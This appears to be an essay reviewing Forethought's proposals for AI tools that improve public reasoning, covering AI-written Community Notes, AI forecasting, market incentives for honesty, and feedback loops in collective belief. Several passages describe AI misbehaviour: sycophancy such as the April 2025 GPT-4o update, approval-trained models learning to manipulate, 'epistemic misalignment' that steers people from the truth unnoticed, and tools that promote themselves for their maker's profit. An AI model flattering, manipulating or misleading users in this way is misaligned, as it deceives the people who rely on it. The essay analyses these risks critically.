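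Their system first predicts which posts are likely to earn a helpful note. Two versions of the Grok model then research the post and draft notes, and other models reject weak drafts. Once a note is submitted, another model monitors its early ratings and deletes it if it seems unlikely to succeed. This saves volunteers' time, and the system used only 22% of all ratings. When the system and another writer both proposed notes on a post, the system was first 60% of the time, not counting notes it later deleted. Human raters still decide which notes X displays.

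In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) independently tested the quality of AI-written notes. They ran their own AI writer on X for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. X displayed 13% of the AI notes and 18% of the human ones. But X gave AI writers access to posts only after enough users had flagged them, so the human notes usually came first and collected more ratings, which raises a note's score. When Li and Bakker compared individual ratings, politically moderate raters scored the AI notes about 10 percentage points higher, even though X labelled those notes as AI-written. Among right-leaning raters, the advantage was only about one point. The AI notes did well on health and conspiracy theories, where good sources exist, and had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content.

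Human raters also catch mistakes. The Columbia Journalism Review found an AI-written note that placed a September 2025 event after the end of Donald Trump's presidency, apparently without accounting for his second term. Raters kept the note from appearing. Forethought's version would publish some notes based on a prediction, so it would lose part of this protection.

It is less clear whether AI is adding to human effort or replacing it. Miller and colleagues report that the number of notes displayed each day has risen 86% since AI writers arrived, and that no human had proposed a note for 42% of the posts that displayed one. But Community Notes was declining before they arrived. Indicator's *Grok, is this true* describes research that found that requests, contributors, notes and ratings all fell in the three months after Grok's launch, though this doesn't prove that Grok was the cause. By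 May 2026, according to Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes*, eight AI accounts were writing half of the visible notes. The system can probably survive losing many of its human writers, but its authority depends on having raters with different views.

### AI forecasters

The best AI forecasters now roughly match professional forecasters on ordinary questions. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) compared ten professionals with the ten best bots on the forecasting platform Metaculus. The professionals won by 0.26 points per question, a margin far too small to distinguish from chance and down from 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the professionals still beat every bot. But in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) reported that a bot was leading the human competitors in another Metaculus contest in late August, while the contest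 was still running.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported a similar result in July on a different set of questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that many of those questions are about subjects such as sports results and temperature records, while Good Judgment's own questions come from decision-makers. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, points out that on some questions ForecastBench gives forecasters the current price from a prediction market, and that no forecaster, human or AI, clearly did better than that price. Parity on those questions is weak evidence about how well people or AI would forecast without a market price.

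For Forethought's purposes, the harder test is a conditional question such as "if we adopt this policy, how will the chance of a crash change?" *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists conditional forecasts among the things researchers still need to test. Forethought had made the related point in February that some of the most important questions are new ones, where past cases help least.

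### How many people should work on this

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt think that about 30% of the people working on existential risk should already be focusing on AI applications, and that the share could reasonably pass half once the applications become a big deal. The 30% includes people working on coordination tools and tools for specific risks as well as epistemic tools. They argue that this work lets people direct huge amounts of AI labour, that few others are doing it, and that many people can contribute at once without competing for the same political influence.

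The proposal has had some effect on people's plans. *Expanding EA's AI builder community* describes rereading the paper several times and being struck by the 30% figure. But it is hard to identify a product that exists because of the sketches, and independent builders were already at work. In *World's First AI Community Note*, Young described an early bot that tended to deny that something had happened after seeing only a small sample of the evidence, and plans to raise money for an organisation to continue the work.

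A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum thought the right share was closer to 5%. They expected the market to build most epistemic and coordination tools, because politicians, business leaders and academics all want better predictions, and companies would pay for help negotiating mergers. They thought the greatest need was for automated research on AI safety, governance and strategy, which companies have less reason to fund and people in the field are well placed to help with.

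In reply, Forethought's side accepted that these tools will eventually have markets, but said the point was to get them sooner, even if only slightly. They also doubted that the most useful epistemic tools would be among the most profitable things to build. The commenter's argument also applies to safety research, since whoever is winning the AI race has an obvious interest in keeping its systems under control.

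Developments in 2026 support the commenter's view on forecasting, where several startups now compete to build the best system, and to some extent on community notes, which X itself has automated. Markets have done less for tools like provenance tracing, which is useful mainly at scale and has no obvious first customer. This suggests choosing carefully which epistemic tools to support. These developments don't settle the percentage, which neither side calculated.

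### Whether the work speeds up AI in general

One worry is that better reasoning tools and other AI applications would also speed up AI research. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt reply that many applications are peripheral to AI progress. They expect a negotiation tool, for example, to have a very small net effect on that progress. The tool might attract some investment to the field, but it would also draw talented people away from other AI work.

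They concede that other applications could have a larger effect, because automating one kind of research may help to automate another. In those cases they would weigh the benefit of having the application earlier against the benefit of giving the world more time to prepare without it. Which is greater depends on how bad one thinks faster AI progress would be, and they acknowledge that people disagree about this. They also think holding back will do more harm as AI applications come to drive more of what matters in the world.

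This is a reasonable way to decide, but Forethought's reassuring example is a coordination tool, and some epistemic tools are harder cases. Forethought doesn't estimate how much these tools would speed up AI research. A database of politicians' broken promises would probably have little effect, while a general method for training better judgement could have a large one.

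## Whether AI will improve or worsen public reasoning on balance

Forethought's publications differ on AI's likely net effect on public reasoning. In March 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote that AI's impact on reasoning would be mixed but would "likely be positive overall". In April 2026, Forethought's essay *The good, the bad and the ugly* concluded that "it could go either way".

Forethought's website credits the later essay to Rose Hadshar and Owen Cotton-Barratt, so the difference doesn't mean that anyone changed their mind. The statements are also compatible, since a good outcome can be likely and still far from certain. The bigger difference is in how large an effect each pair of authors expects. MacAskill and Moorhouse list benefits they want people to increase and harms they want people to reduce. Hadshar and Cotton-Barratt think it "decently likely" that public reasoning will become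 much better or much worse than it has ever been, because early gains or losses could compound. Yang and colleagues take a similar view of the stakes in their 2026 review. They think AI could improve reasoning more than any earlier technology, but that this won't happen by default.

### Whether gains and losses compound

The 2026 essay mainly argues that people use their judgement to choose the tools and sources that shape it. Someone who reasons well from good information can recognise a better tool and switch to it, but someone who has been misled may not notice that anything is wrong, particularly if others are working to keep them misled. Hadshar and Cotton-Barratt see the Scientific Revolution and the Enlightenment as periods when good reasoning led to more of it. Cults are an example of bad reasoning sustaining itself. They often make members live together and cut off friends who ask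 questions, and Scientology treats psychiatry's rejection of its claims as evidence of a conspiracy.

AI adds another feedback loop, because developers train new models partly on text that older models wrote. Accurate text makes later models more likely to be accurate, and errors can spread in the same way. Marchal and colleagues imagine an AI agent writing a report on market sentiment that other AI systems then repeat as news. Anyone looking for confirmation could find a dozen sources, all based on the first agent's guess.

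Hadshar and Cotton-Barratt accept that several things have kept such loops in check. Maintaining high standards takes effort, which people stop making when things are going well. Spreading lies takes willing helpers, and bigger lies provoke more opposition. Liars become subtler when checking improves, and people who have lost trust in their sources find new ways to check them. Beliefs can also drift only so far before they conflict with reality or with what people in other countries say.

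The essay argues that AI could weaken all of these checks. A propagandist with enough computing power needs few human helpers. AI changes conditions much faster than people and institutions can adapt. People whose AI systems filter everything they read may rarely hear from outsiders. Hadshar and Cotton-Barratt think decline may be more likely than improvement to become self-reinforcing, though they haven't explored the question deeply. Closed information bubbles could spread faster than regulators react. If people used provenance tracing by default, politicians would respond with more evasive language, which would limit the gain but probably not cancel it.

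However, feedback alone doesn't produce extremes. Suppose an improvement of 10 points leads to a further 5, then 2.5, and so on. The total approaches 20 but never exceeds it. If each round instead added slightly more than the one before, the gains would continue until something else stopped them. The essay doesn't estimate which case is closer to the truth, and its historical examples can't settle the question because the loop was strong in all of them.

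The data so far suggest a fairly weak feedback loop. *Doom Researching* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted information seeking, describes a study that found sudden, lasting drops in diversity after the release of new GPT models. But diversity rose in some periods, and the study reported only partial support for a feedback loop. The review also cites de Rooij and Biskjaer's meta-analysis of 19 studies, which found that AI use makes people's ideas slightly more alike. Neither result shows that people's beliefs became less accurate.

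A bleaker picture comes from a mathematical model in *Human-AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse* (2026). It treats human thinking, the data people produce and the AI models trained on that data as one system. As people depend more on AI, all three get worse. The paper describes the failure using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

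D(model ‖ human) falls while D(model ‖ world) rises

In the model's equations, AI systems match what people write more and more closely, while both drift away from the facts. People would find this hard to notice because the AI would agree with them. But the decline depends on how strongly relying on AI degrades thinking and data in the model, and nobody has measured the strength of that effect in the real world.

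### Whether customers reward honest AI

MacAskill and Moorhouse are optimistic in the 2025 paper partly because they expect that users in an open market will prefer honest and reliable models, so competing companies will build them. They acknowledge that this is an assumption.

*Beware Epistemic Collapse*, a reply to their paper, rejects it. Its author points out that social media companies already optimise for engagement over truth, that users keep choosing content that confirms their biases, and that sycophancy is a serious problem in current AI. The author expects this to get worse in an intelligence explosion, when people whose basic beliefs are under attack may want comfort and a coherent story, and would find it harder to tell which AI system was truthful.

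As the conspiracy experiments showed, people don't necessarily see a chatbot that argues for falsehoods as biased, and customers can't reward honesty that they can't detect. There is also some evidence that user approval can push a model towards flattery. An update to GPT-4o in April 2025 made it excessively agreeable, and OpenAI said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback. But many users complained, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. Customers do punish blatant flattery, but they may not notice subtler flattery.

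*A Sketch of AI-Driven Epistemic Lock-In* (Gooen, 2025), a short piece of speculative fiction, imagines how a market could fail even if everyone could look up which AI was best. The most accurate system is slow, expensive and unpleasant to talk to, and only hedge funds and a few academics use it. Most other people use systems that share their politics, and managers buy confident ones with attractive graphics. At first, the accurate system's supporters win money by betting against the others. The rival systems then learn to agree with it about precise, near-term facts and to disagree instead about claims that nobody can test. In the end, most people trust one system completely and never leave it.

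That is only a story, but it suggests that a market for honesty is likely to work where users lose something when their AI is wrong. A hedge fund loses money, but a voter with a mistaken view of trade policy loses almost nothing, because one vote hardly ever changes the result. A commenter on Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* hoped that as more businesses adopt AI, they will demand systems that are correct rather than pleasant. This seems reasonable, and voters would benefit if AI developers sold everyone the same models, though less if they tuned their consumer products separately.

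### Questions whose answers are hard to check

On many important questions, even a customer who wants the truth can't easily check whether an AI has found it. On LessWrong, a commenter on *The good, the bad and the ugly* argued that AI already thinks faster and knows more than any human, but that this has helped surprisingly little outside fields like mathematics and coding. The commenter still couldn't trust an AI to judge the conclusions of a paper from an unfamiliar field. Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for work on cryptography and cryptocurrency, has a similar concern. In Forethought's podcast interview *Could AI help solve philosophy*, Dai and Moorhouse discussed whether AI's philosophical and strategic competence must lag dangerously behind its technical ability.

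In mathematics and coding, developers can have a model attempt a problem many times, check each answer with a program, and reinforce whatever worked. No program can check a theory of justice or a 30-year strategy. Developers can use human approval instead, but a model trained on approval may learn to sound convincing. The commenter therefore expected AI to get better at manipulating people faster than it gets better at advising them.

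The commenter said that AI's ability to judge an unfamiliar paper had not noticeably improved, while its mathematics and coding had improved in large jumps. This is one user's experience, not a measurement. If the explanation about training is right, AI should do much better on the parts of a field where success can be measured than on the parts that rely on judgement.

Another commenter expected general reasoning to improve. The commenter thought language models are behind on metacognition, the ability to monitor one's own thinking, but are improving, and that researchers are trying several ways to help them catch up.

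The most detailed reply to the objection is *Can AI do philosophy?*, a guest post by Bentham's Bulldog, a pseudonymous writer who was a visiting scholar at Forethought. The writer puts the odds at about 60% that people could in principle build AI that discovers the right answers to important moral questions, and argues that even if AI fell short, it would probably get closer than humans. Evolution selected people for survival and reproduction, yet they can do some philosophy, so a general ability to reason may carry over to questions outside its training.

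Bentham's Bulldog also describes two ways to make this happen on purpose. In the "escalating ladder", human philosophers grade AI systems on the quality of their reasoning, whether or not they agree with the conclusions. The best systems then grade the next generation, and so on. This relies on people recognising better philosophy than they could write themselves. Carl Shulman's plan is to build several superintelligent systems that reason in different ways. One might give more weight to intuitions about particular cases, and another to simple theories. People would test them on questions with known answers and then ask the most accurate ones about philosophy.

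Bentham's Bulldog accepts that either plan could fail. The ladder needs judges that can recognise work better than their own at every step, and they may lose that ability at some level. The ladder could also produce ever more skilful systems that never converge on the truth, if the ideal Kantian philosopher is neither better nor worse than the ideal utilitarian. Shulman's plan works only if the ways of reasoning that succeed on checkable questions also succeed on the rest. But success in ethics may depend on starting with the right intuitions, in which case testing a system on physics and forecasting wouldn't help.

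### Tools that mislead without anyone noticing

People may rely on AI even on subjects where they can't check it. *AI for AI for Epistemics*, which Cotton-Barratt wrote with Lukas Finnveden, calls one result "epistemic misalignment", where a powerful tool steers people away from the truth and nobody can tell. This is a case of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop working well once people optimise for it. Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden are most worried about conceptual research, where it is hard to tell a clarifying idea from one that merely feels satisfying. If developers reward a model for ideas that people find helpful, they may get one that is very good at making ideas feel satisfying. The model could do great damage even without any desire for power. For example, it could persuade people to hand the universe to digital minds that aren't conscious, or to mistreat conscious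 ones.

Using AI to check AI leads to a regress, because someone must then check the checker. Small errors might shrink or grow at each step.

The essay's other main worry is "trust lock-in", in which many people come to rely on a tool that doesn't deserve their trust and is hard to displace. Somebody with an agenda could build such a tool deliberately. Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden think it may be more likely that a mediocre product arrives early, becomes popular and then recommends itself over better rivals because its maker profits. They see lock-in as the central danger for tools that track misinformation. Building a good one currently takes editorial judgement, which responsible organisations tend to have more of. Once AI can do the building, the main requirement will be computing power, which anyone can buy.

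Forecasting worries them less, because forecasts can be checked against what happens. To improve it, they suggest training models only on text from before a certain date, so researchers can test forecasting methods on later events the models can't know about. But a forecaster that everyone trusted could make its own predictions come true, for example by predicting a run on a bank, though they think that problem is a long way off.

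For epistemic misalignment, they propose studying how current tools fail and working out what it would mean for a tool to be well calibrated where there is no ground truth, or independent standard, to check it against. They also suggest looking for self-play methods (in which a model improves by working with or against copies of itself) that researchers have good reason to think would lead towards the truth. They admit they have no clear picture of the solution.

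The essay's remedies for trust lock-in are more practical. Builders should make their tools open to inspection, so that people can settle disputes about them by looking at the record. Ideally, the builders would also be organisations that don't profit from engagement or political influence. Such organisations rarely have much computing power, so the essay suggests that they publish evaluations of other people's tools, which takes less of it than building their own. Audits can reveal that a tool favours its maker, but these measures would do much less about epistemic misalignment, because auditors can't find errors they don't know how to recognise.

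Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden also want some tools in use early, before they are very good, to build familiarity and get feedback. This could create the lock-in they fear. They reply that some tool will get the advantage of being first anyway, and that it would be bad if the people most worried about misplaced trust left that position to others. This is persuasive if the early tool is easy to replace, but one that locked users in would be harmful whoever built it.

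A commenter on the essay, evidently Wei Dai, asked why its authors hadn't called for progress on metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophy is and how it makes progress. Dai thought this was the only way to become justifiably confident that the problem was solved, and worried that a list of partial remedies would lead AI companies to think they could handle it. One of the authors replied that they were aiming for partial measures that, with some luck, would lead to a good result. The author didn't estimate the remaining risk, but doubted that even a very long pause in AI development would make it very low. The author also doubted that solving metaphilosophy would be enough, because "people might not care about doing good philosophy". Dai replied that understanding a subject helps people to value it, as happened with mathematics and science.

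### Whether people want to know

That doubt applies to reasoning tools of every kind. A commenter on *The good, the bad and the ugly*, apparently Oly Sourbut, who co-wrote the design sketches, described good collective reasoning as roughly the product of how much people try to understand and how well they are able to. If either factor is close to zero, raising the other achieves little. Forethought's tools mostly help with ability, by making claims much easier to trace and check. The commenter suggested that motivation may be most of the overall task.

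The alternative to trying to understand is what the comment called "tribal cognition", which means saying and even believing things mainly to build and keep alliances. According to the comment, people turn to it when they feel threatened or when the truth is so hard to find that looking for it is seldom worthwhile. An intelligence explosion could easily create both conditions, and politicians can create them deliberately by exaggerating dangers and flooding the public with contradictory claims.

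Experience with fact-checking gives this objection some support. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that fact-checking organisations have had limited influence, although the evidence is usually easy to find. Few people use or trust them, and people can keep a political view after accepting that a fact behind it was wrong. They propose putting context next to a claim, as Community Notes does, so that readers don't have to look for it. Tools can also earn trust through a good track record or by letting users vote. *Beware Epistemic Collapse* replies that there won't be time to build track records during an intelligence explosion, which is a good reason to start building them now.

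The motivation objection is weaker against tools that change what speakers gain by lying. The tools Forethought sketches are meant to reward honesty, and a politician may become more careful if a few journalists check every statement, even if most voters never do. Readers would only need to care when a journalist reports a lie. The commenter also noted that the two factors affect each other, because people may try harder to find the truth when it is easier to find. Hadshar and Cotton-Barratt mention that AI could also help indirectly, by making people richer and healthier and giving them more free time to think.

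Adoption is likely to be uneven, with organisations using some of the tools before consumers do. How much this matters depends on whose reasoning has to improve, which Hadshar and Cotton-Barratt leave open. If elections have to go well, the tools must reach people who haven't sought them out. If a few dozen decisions by governments and AI companies matter most, far fewer people need to use the tools, but those people include leaders who now choose their advisers largely for loyalty.
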